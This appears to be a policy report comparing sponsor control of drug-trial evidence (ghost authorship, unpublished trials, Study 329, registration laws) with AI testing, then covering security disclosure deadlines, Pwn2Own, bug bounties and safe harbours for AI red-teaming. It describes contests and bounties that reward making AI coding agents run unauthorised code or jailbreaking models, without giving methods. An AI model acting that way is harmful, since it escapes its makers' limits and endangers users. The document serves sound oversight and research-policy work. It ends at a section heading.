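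The sponsoring company often writes the protocol, which sets the doses, the criteria for choosing patients and the outcomes to measure. Outside doctors treat the patients, but the company's statisticians may analyse the data, and its staff or a hired writer may draft the paper. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994–95. None of the protocols or papers stated explicitly that the doctors who ran the trial would write, or had written, the manuscript.

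The four controls over AI tests have close counterparts in this process:

| Control in an AI test | Counterpart in a sponsored drug trial |
|---|---|
| Model version | The dose, the comparator and the type of patient |
| Access terms | What the outside doctors may see, and whether the company may stop the trial |
| Data ownership | Who keeps the patient records and the trial database |
| Publication | Who approves or delays the paper |

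The choice of comparator can determine a trial's result before the trial starts. A new drug looks more effective when the rival drug's dose is too low, and seems to have fewer side effects when that dose is too high. Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors.

Contracts usually settle the other three controls. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), a Danish summary of the researchers' own study, covers 44 company-initiated trial protocols from 1994–95. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. The sponsor could see accumulating results in 16 trials, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published trial reports mentioned these terms. The researchers found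 similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

Companies have fair reasons for some of these terms. Advance review can catch errors, and a sponsor must be able to stop a trial that is harming patients. But a right to stop "for any reason" also lets the sponsor stop a trial that is about to produce an unwelcome result.

Later, larger studies found much the same. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* covered 647 industry-backed protocols approved by ethics committees in three countries between 2000 and 2003. The papers reporting on these trials did not mention 74% of the publication agreements documented in the protocols. In 18 cases, the authors' statements suggested that the company had imposed no constraints, although the protocol contained some.

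*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (2021) found explicit limits on publication in 29 of 32 trials funded entirely by industry, and in one of ten funded partly by industry. The patients' consent documents mentioned neither these limits nor who owned the data. The patients were in much the same position as the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems without knowing that OpenAI would own their work.

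### How much better sponsored trials look

In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. The review drew on 75 papers that had each compared sponsored studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

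Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared results on harms, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

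Ordinary quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients properly, hiding the assignments, following patients to the end and reporting the outcomes they had planned to report, and they had satisfactory blinding more often. A reader using a standard checklist would therefore have trusted a sponsored trial at least as much as an independent one. However, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

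This comparison alone cannot prove that sponsorship changes results, because companies may pay to test better drugs. Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same two drugs but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three that others funded.

Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across antidepressants and antipsychotics with this equation:

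*y* = α + β*S* + γ*X* + *G* + ε

Here *y* is a drug's measured benefit relative to the other treatments in its trial, and *S* is 1 if its maker was involved and 0 if not. *X* stands for details such as the measurement scale, and ε is the unexplained remainder. *G* is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so that β reflects only cases where the same drug was tested against the same alternative under different sponsors. The estimate of β was 0.17 standard deviations, on a base of 0.35, so a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

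Oostrom then found that differences in dose, trial length, enrolment and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, with a margin of error from −38% to 45%. Missing trials explained much more. Of 163 suitable depression trials preregistered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials existed for every one included. When Oostrom filled the gaps with results like those of known unpublished trials, the effect shrank by between 20% and 90%, depending on how many trials were assumed to be missing. Publication bias is probably the main cause, but its exact share is uncertain.

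This also helps to explain the Cochrane result. Reviewers can apply a quality checklist only to the trials they can find, and those may all be sound even when companies have not published the trials with disappointing results.

Sponsorship does not always inflate the measured effect. Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, found larger benefits when they had no industry funding, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. A plausible reason for the smaller benefits in sponsored studies is that a company needs accurate animal results before it spends millions on human trials. An AI company has a similar motive to test honestly before a launch, when it can still fix the problems it finds,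 but less motive to be honest in its public summary.

### Journals compared with the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. To win approval, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including those that failed. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues treated these reports as a complete list of trials for 12 antidepressants and compared them with what journals had published. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison, under the same main title, for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

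| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive in the FDA's view | 38 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| – of which unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| – published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| – published in line with the FDA's view | 3 | 7 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The effects are differences between drug and placebo in standard deviations. Among published trials of the older antidepressants, 94% appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published trials also made the drugs seem 32% more effective than they were. Of the 36 unfavourable results, 33 either went unpublished or were published as favourable, a larger share than in the invented example of 100 AI models, where half of the bad reports went missing.

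The 2008 paper could not determine whether sponsors had held back manuscripts or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's data suggest that sponsors held them back. The link between a drug's success and publication was much stronger when the drug's maker was involved, and journals had little reason to treat those trials differently.

Vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, shows how accurate papers can mislead as a set. Its makers ran seven trials, and journals published the two that succeeded but none of the five that failed. The explanation is partly innocent, because some of the failed trials used doses that the FDA later did not clearly approve. When Turner and colleagues counted only the clearly approved doses, the inflation for vilazodone fell almost to zero. But readers could not weigh that explanation without knowing that the five trials existed.

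The makers of another drug, desvenlafaxine, published two failed trials as a single success. They combined the trials and replaced the planned method of accounting for patients who dropped out. With the planned method, the combined result was not statistically significant. Hosts of AI contests have the same freedom if they wait until after testing to settle on a measure, as NIST did in its ARIA pilot.

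### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil. The company's Study 329 compared paroxetine with an older drug, imipramine, and with a placebo in 275 adolescents with major depression. The trial lasted eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors published the results in a leading journal of child psychiatry and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

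According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, documents from later lawsuits indicate that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the paper, starting from a summary of the sponsor's report, and that the named authors had limited input. The paper's acknowledgments list her contribution as "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the study to doctors prescribing the drug to adolescents. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the named authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

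Critics also compared the paper with the trial's plan and records. According to The Hospitalist's *System has failed*, they concluded that the authors had added outcome measures, mixed up primary and secondary outcomes, and played down a nonsignificant result on a primary outcome. The authors had also changed their position on whether suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric events were related to the drug.

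New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including allegations that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article.

Outside researchers reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015). They found that scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour and other serious harms.

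The finding on harms required patient records, because a summary table would have repeated the first analysis's labels. The reanalysts had the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that these forms let them reclassify events that the first analysis had miscategorized, such as those labeled "mood lability" when "suicidality" was more accurate.

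The reanalysts were not neutral. Jon Jureidini, one of the seven, had published criticism of the paper in 2008, and his view could have influenced how events were reclassified, which takes judgement. The efficacy finding depends less on judgement because it comes from the scores.

The paper carried no warning until 30 September 2025, when the journal added an expression of concern, three weeks after a lawyer had sued its owner and publisher to force a retraction. Other papers had cited it 451 times by then. A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 because the lawyer had not plausibly shown that the article was a consumer product, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026). The journal had not finished its own review by then. Researchers who combine antidepressant trials in adolescents still have to deal with old papers like it. In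 *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much trials with serious data problems had affected the estimates.

The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, so its control over approval worked. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA hasn't approved, and many relied on journals when deciding whether to do so.

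### Registration before the first patient

Journals introduced the first broad remedy. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish only trials that researchers had registered publicly before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials starting from 1 July 2005, with a short grace period for older ones. Registrations rose by 73% in five months.

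A register exposes missing trials and makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the data, provided that somebody compares the entry with the paper. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, found a jump in the number of results at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance among trials that companies had not registered in advance, which suggests that researchers adjusted or selected some results to reach significance.

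Oostrom found that the advantage from sponsorship shrank significantly after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials. Turner and colleagues found that journals accurately reported 47% of negative trials of the newer antidepressants, up from 11% for the older ones (4 of 37, slightly more than in the 2008 paper). They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

Neither study shows that registration alone caused the improvement. A reporting law followed in 2007, and the lawsuits and publicity over antidepressants gave companies another reason to be careful. Turner and colleagues accept that much of the improvement might have happened without the new rules.

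Journals have also enforced their registration rule unevenly, and many still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. Even when a trial is registered, its published results may differ from those in the register. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, checked late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy with the register in 74% of them. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but registration does little good unless someone checks for the serious ones.

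### The 2007 law and its uncollected fines

In 2007 the US Congress made registration a legal duty and added a duty to report results. For the trials the law covers, the sponsor or lead researcher must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Summary results are due within 12 months of the primary completion date, when the last data on the main outcome are collected, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The results are posted on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not a journal publishes them.

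*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared 101 trials from before the law applied with 41 from after, all supporting new approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. The share with results on the public site rose from 10% to 100%. Among trials without a positive result, 17 of 29 went unpublished or appeared with a misleading interpretation before the law, compared with one of six afterwards, though six trials are too few for a firm conclusion.

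Compliance was much worse across all trials. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half complied and that the government had never imposed a fine. Turner and colleagues report that by early 2022 the government could have charged more than $5 billion in fines but had collected none, which they blame on a lack of political will. The contrast with the 41 trials makes sense, because a company seeking approval has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, while a sponsor with nothing pending had little to fear.

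The law also covers only some trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the site held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024 and that most were outside the law's requirements. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 trials on the site that were past the usual deadline without results. Only four of them were breaking the US law. Universities have less money at stake than drug companies, so commercial interest is not the only reason results go missing. Many are probably missing because researchers lose interest or aren't paid to do the paperwork.

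### Who gets to see the data

Registers hold summaries, and Study 329 showed that a summary can conceal findings in the underlying data. The next remedy is to give that data to a trial's authors and, ideally, to outsiders.

Progress on control of and access to trial data has been poor. Sponsors owned the data in 19 of the 32 fully industry-funded trials in the 2021 study, and the protocols of the other 13 left ownership unclear. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 prominent industry-sponsored trials. Most made their full protocol (359) and statistical plan (336) available, but only five made their data openly available. In 123 trials, all the analysts were from industry.

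Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Having only industry analysts made no statistically clear difference to how often results favoured the sponsor. Outside analysts may add little protection, or they may have mostly joined trials whose design had already largely determined the result.

Patient privacy is a good reason not to put raw records online, but a company can still show them to a trial's own authors and give outside analysts access under agreed conditions. Outsiders have reanalysed the raw records of very few trials, partly because the work is slow and brings little reward. By the time the reanalysis of Study 329 appeared, the trial had already been the subject of a fraud suit and a criminal settlement.

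### The regulator's own analysis

The FDA avoids several of these problems because it sees the protocol before the trial begins, so a company can't hide a failed trial or change its main outcome without the agency knowing. FDA statisticians also receive individual patient data and can run the analysis themselves. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* argues that this process leaves less room for manipulation than a journal article does. Turner and colleagues treat the FDA's reviews as a gold standard for the same reason.

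For years, though, the FDA's better information did little to help doctors, who relied on journals. Its reviews became useful to outsiders when researchers obtained them and compared them with the published papers.

Regulatory review also leaves the company in charge of much of the trial design. The FDA recommends testing a new antidepressant against both a placebo and the current standard treatment, but the company proposes the doses and runs the trials. It can also run more trials after some fail. The FDA approved vilazodone after two of seven trials succeeded.

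### How far the comparison with AI holds

The estimates of sponsorship bias in drug trials cannot be applied to AI, because they come from thousands of trials with similar designs and standard outcomes, while AI contests lack a shared definition of a jailbreak. The bias in AI testing could be smaller, since vendors want to find dangerous flaws before their customers do, or larger, since vendors work under fewer rules. But it arises in the same way as in drug trials, when results go unpublished and sponsors choose the comparisons.

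A drug also stays the same after its trial, and Prozac, approved in 1987, is still among the most common antidepressants. By contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Under a 12-month deadline for results, many reports would cover models that customers had stopped using. Even the 21 days that US law allows for registration would be too long. Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge lasted seven days, so the host of a similar test could see every result before deciding whether to register it.

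Registration and reporting deadlines can still work despite this difference if the deadlines are much shorter and each entry identifies the exact version tested. An outsider could also repeat many AI tests in days if the vendor kept the old version available, whereas repeating a late-stage drug trial takes years and costs tens of millions of dollars.

A bigger obstacle is that AI companies can usually launch a model without anyone's permission. The FDA has a nearly complete list of relevant trials because companies need its approval to sell a drug. Independent analysis by a regulator is therefore the remedy that transfers least well to AI, even though it was probably the most reliable in medicine. A government institute can still do excellent work on the models a company agrees to share, but it cannot tell how many tests the company ran but did not disclose.

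Registration also depended on journal editors' power to refuse papers on unregistered trials. Drug companies registered their trials because they wanted papers in respected journals that doctors would read and sales staff could hand out. AI companies mostly announce their test results on their own websites, where no editor can reject them. A voluntary register of AI tests would probably attract the companies with the least to hide, unless contest hosts, government institutes or large customers required registration.

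Registering AI tests poses much less danger to the public than releasing their raw data. The transcript of a successful attack on an AI model might help someone cause harm, whereas data from a failed antidepressant trial would not. A register entry need only state that a test took place, which version was tested, under what terms, and the overall result. ClinicalTrials.gov also uses summaries. Full AI records could go to a few vetted analysts, much as medical researchers can examine patient files without publishing them. The history of drug data suggests that companies will rarely offer such access unprompted.

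The easiest remedy is to state in every report what the contract allowed the sponsor to do, a step medicine neglected for decades. This reveals no trade secrets or attack methods, and it works as well for a model that changes every month as for a drug. METR did this when it described Anthropic's right to redact its November 2026 assessment, so its readers knew more about the sponsor's powers than readers of any of the 44 Danish trials did.

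## Rules of security research: deadlines, hacking contests and legal protection

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program that anyone can buy already has the evidence and can publish it without asking the maker. Doctors who doubted a sponsored drug trial, by contrast, usually needed data that only the company or a regulator held. Being able to publish gave security researchers bargaining power, and the rules that resulted give a vendor time to repair a flaw but don't let it keep the flaw secret for good.

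### What a disclosure deadline does

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher first sends the vendor a private technical description of a flaw. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and releases it to users. The researcher then publishes the details so that other people can check the repair and look for similar flaws elsewhere.

Researchers and vendors have long disagreed about what should happen when a vendor doesn't release a patch. Under the older practice, the vendor chose when the flaw would be made public. Members of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had worked that way for over a decade. Google Project Zero (2019) says that many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

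The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to release a patch. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes the rule that applied from 2021 until November 2026. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, users had 30 days to install it, and the team published the details on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published then, unless the vendor had promised a patch within two more weeks. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days.

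If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero still publishes the details, along with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. It reasons that a problem the vendor doesn't regard as a security flaw needs no secrecy. Testers in OpenAI's biology bounty can't publish findings that the company rejects, because their secrecy agreement covers all findings.

### How often vendors fix flaws in time

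Project Zero began to allow grace periods in February 2015. From then until July 2025, it counted 1,927 flaws under the deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and 238 more during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. The count excludes flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022) analysed 376 reports from 2019 to 2021, and 14 of them were for such flaws.

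Vendors also fixed flaws faster, taking 52 days on average in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped, but Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may get quicker attention than other people's because vendors know the team will publish. Project Zero has heard that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying work on other researchers' reports. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers, also credits a cut in its deadline from 180 to 120 days with helping to shorten vendors' repair times.

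The record for 2026 is less impressive. Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page, as updated on 3 November, lists 46 reports from this year whose 90 days had run out. Vendors had dealt with 37 of them in time and three more within the next two weeks, and six were still open. Five of those six concerned Google's Android software or Pixel phones. Project Zero's staff work for Google, yet they list Google's missed deadlines in the same table as everyone else's. A published rule that leaves little room for discretion can evidently give a company's own team some of an outsider's independence.

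### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced the 90+30 rule. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

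Project Zero will now publish details of a bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Vendors will have to work much faster. Of the 46 bugs reported in 2026, they had fixed only 15 within 30 days.

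Fox (2026), writing for the software vendor Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, makes the opposite case, arguing that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. A rushed patch can fail or break something else, but a small staff doesn't always slow patching. The maintainers of FreeType, a free font library, fixed all four of Project Zero's 2026 reports within four days, while Samsung's mobile division took between 36 and 77 days for each report it fixed.

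| Who reports the flaw | Time before details appear |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch that arrives in time |
| Project Zero, new rule | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 |
| ZDI | 120 days |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days by default |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |

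The last row concerns flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the cut from 90 days, which takes effect in 2027, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Anthropic thus accepts that a month is enough for another vendor to repair a serious flaw before the public learns the details. It would be awkward for the company to argue that outsiders who find flaws in its own models should wait indefinitely to publish them, although a jailbreak is harder to repair than most software flaws.

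### Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own, a series of hacking contests, researchers break into well-known products in front of the organisers for prize money. They won $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws in Berlin in May 2026 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*) and $1,262,000 for 98 in Ireland in October (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*).

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs the contests and belongs to Trend Micro, a company that sells security software. Trend Micro writes the rules and decides whether an attempt has succeeded. Under ZDI's Berlin rules, targets run in their default settings on the latest, fully updated operating system. A contestant gets three attempts of ten minutes each, and the flaw must be new to both the vendor and ZDI.

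These conditions make a success hard to dismiss, because the vendor can't blame a missing update or unusual settings. Contestants must also record the exact version in a written report, a step that many of the AI contests omitted. A vendor can still spoil a contestant's entry by releasing a patch just before the event, but its customers then get the patch too.

Vendors sponsor the contest. Meta, Synology and QNAP supported the 2025 Irish event (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*). According to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, helped raise the prize for breaking Firecracker, its software for isolating customers' programs from each other. AWS employees could not enter that contest. A sponsor's money can steer researchers towards some products and away from others, but in this case it gave them more reason to attack the sponsor's own software.

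The contest also doesn't depend on vendors' goodwill. Most vendors contribute nothing, and some even refuse to receive the reports on their products, according to *Adventures in Disclosure* (Childs, 2023). ZDI can buy a printer or install a browser without their help. Expensive hardware is sometimes an exception, such as the cars that Tesla has supplied.

In its regular programme, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) pays researchers with its own money for the flaws they find, before telling the vendor. TechTarget contrasts this with HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose clients are the vendors. At Pwn2Own, winners hand over a working exploit and a full explanation, which become Trend Micro's property, and ZDI passes the details to the vendor. In its *Disclosure Policy*, ZDI promises that it will never keep a flaw quiet because a vendor doesn't want to fix it, and that it will publish a summary of its dealings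 with such a vendor.

Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the flaws. It uses them to improve its own products, and its customers may receive protection as soon as ZDI notifies the vendor, months before the public gets the details. Like Gray Swan, it earns money from other companies' weaknesses, but most of its income doesn't come from the companies whose products it tests, so it has less reason to treat them leniently.

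The public learns on the day of the contest which product was hacked and by whom, but the method is published later. ZDI's general policy allows 120 days, although securitypointbreak (2026), a security news site, reports 90 days for flaws from the contest. The vendor can delay the release of details that attackers could use, but not the embarrassing news that its product was hacked.

A product may survive Pwn2Own simply because nobody who had found a suitable flaw entered. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), which announces the organiser's next Irish contest, notes that nobody produced a working WhatsApp exploit at the 2025 event, but says the organiser knows the flaws are there. Because too many people had registered for Berlin, ZDI also limited the 2026 Irish event to 80 entries and mostly to people who had already earned $15,000 from it, so fewer newcomers can try.

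Since May 2026, Pwn2Own's targets have included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that write and run programs, with a $40,000 prize for breaking either. To win, a contestant has to make the agent run unauthorised code outside the limits its maker set. Jailbreaks don't count unless they cross those limits, and the Zero Day Initiative's October rules also exclude prompts that merely coerce a model into doing harm. Judges can see immediately whether forbidden code has run, but they might disagree about whether an answer about a toxin was detailed enough. Pwn2Own therefore tests AI products much as it tests other software, and leaves out the kind of failure that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own bounties cover.

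### The Voting Village

The organisers of the Voting Village, which DEF CON first hosted in 2017, went further than Pwn2Own. The makers of US voting machines did not want to supply them, so the organisers bought used ones on eBay and from other second-hand sources. Visitors could open the cases, copy the software and try whatever they liked. They found ways into every type of machine there, and one researcher took control of an old model over its wireless connection in under two hours.

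The makers and some election officials objected that these conditions were unrealistic. ES&S, the largest US manufacturer, told its customers in 2018 that hackers would naturally get into some machines when they had unlimited access and no poll workers, locks, seals or passwords to stop them. The National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents many of the officials who run state elections, complained that the event did not reproduce the networks or physical security of a real election.

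They had a point, because Virginia had already withdrawn the machine that was hacked over its wireless connection in 2015, two years before the event, and a flaw that takes an hour and a screwdriver to exploit is little evidence of the odds of a stolen election. The objection is weaker when the attacker works in the warehouse where the machines spend most of the year, or when the flaw is in software that every unit shares. Virginia evidently took the findings seriously, because it withdrew its remaining paperless touchscreen machines within weeks of the 2017 event.

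The makers could also have answered the complaint by lending current machines with the usual protections. In 2023 ES&S and two other manufacturers did something similar at a separate forum run by an industry group, where they let selected researchers examine newer equipment if the researchers followed coordinated disclosure. Both kinds of test were imperfect, because the one open to anyone used old machines and the makers had a say over who examined the new ones.

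### Bounties that pay for silence

Some company bounties are public, while others admit only invited researchers, who may have to keep even the programme's existence secret. The company usually decides whether researchers may ever publish their findings.

J.M. Porup collected criticisms of this arrangement for the trade magazine CSO in 2020. He mainly argued that platforms let vendors buy researchers' silence, because researchers had to accept secrecy terms to get the money and, often, a promise of legal protection. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive who helped start Microsoft's first bounties, told him that the more secret a bounty is, the more it serves marketing rather than security. A company with a private programme can advertise that it welcomes hackers while keeping their findings secret.

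In the worst known example, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers in 2016. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign secrecy agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Few bounties involve such conduct, but the case shows why a payment with no publication date deserves suspicion.

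A ban on publishing a report should end once the flaw is repaired, although vendors can fairly answer that some companies would offer no bounty if every report became public. Gray Swan's 2025 contest required only 30 days of silence after the event, so a ban with an end date can work even for contests on unreleased AI models.

| Control | Pwn2Own | Voting Village | Private bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
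| Version tested | Organiser installs current software | Whatever the organisers can obtain | Vendor |
| Access terms | Organiser | Organisers | Vendor |
| Ownership of findings | Organiser, which passes the details to the vendor | Organisers and participants | Usually vendor |
| Publication | Result at once, method after a deadline | Organisers | Vendor's permission usually needed |

### What the law protects

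Buying a product does not always make it legal to take it apart. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of US copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on software. Vendors have threatened researchers with both laws. Childs recalls that vendors answered some of ZDI's reports with lawyers' letters, and that one vendor copied in the FBI.

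In 2015, copyright officials approved a copyright exemption for good-faith security research on some devices, including voting machines. It took effect in late 2016, months before the first Voting Village. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the findings mainly to make that type of product safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the product's owner.

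The 2022 policy is a promise about prosecutions that a later administration can withdraw. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or gives dangerous medical advice. Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told a conference in August that the computer crime law would probably not change soon (Whittaker, 2026, *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*).

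In 2024, AI researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 of copyright law to study bias and other harmful output in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request. The Copyright Office rejected it in October, accepting that the research mattered but concluding that section 1201 was not the obstacle. A tester who types an unusual prompt probably doesn't break a digital lock. The vendor's terms of service and its power to close accounts stop the research, and a copyright exemption would not have changed either.

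### Safe harbours and flaw reports for AI

The decision left it to the vendors to provide the missing protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had already proposed how in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and several hundred researchers and others signed a letter in support. They asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow the usual disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for doing so.

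The second promise, not to close researchers' accounts, matters more than it did for ordinary software, because an AI company can stop a test by closing an account, without taking legal action. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, closed the artist Reid Southen's accounts after he showed that the generator could reproduce frames from films. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers, so that the company being tested would not choose its own testers. At a minimum, they suggested, companies should offer a fair appeal to those they ban.

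AI companies offer researchers partial legal protection. OpenAI widened its policy to cover some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. At that time, Anthropic and Meta also promised protection for certain research, but kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise protects researchers least when their findings embarrass the company. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can choose to adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith testing of their own AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. A promise not to sue doesn't by itself stop a company from closing a tester's account.

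*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, turns from protecting testers to handling the flaws they find. It calls for standard flaw reports, much like those that participants wrote about OLMo at DEF CON in 2024; company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws; and a shared system for passing reports on. The shared system is necessary because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so several companies may need to fix it, whereas a flaw in a printer usually has one vendor to repair it.

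FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, is an attempt to build that system. It lets a person fill in one form and send it to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases, or download the report and handle it alone. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve existing channels and found that only three let people report anonymously, eight shared reports with other organisations and nine allowed some form of public disclosure. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some people posted their jailbreaks on social media instead.

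OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the system, which should make them more willing to read the reports it sends. The system also makes it easier for a researcher to show that several organisations received the same report on the same day. A vendor would find it harder to deny knowing about a flaw that CERT/CC also has on file. But delivering a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it or set a date for publication. A tester who has signed a bounty's secrecy agreement also may not be free to send the report elsewhere.

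### What changes when the vendor hosts the product

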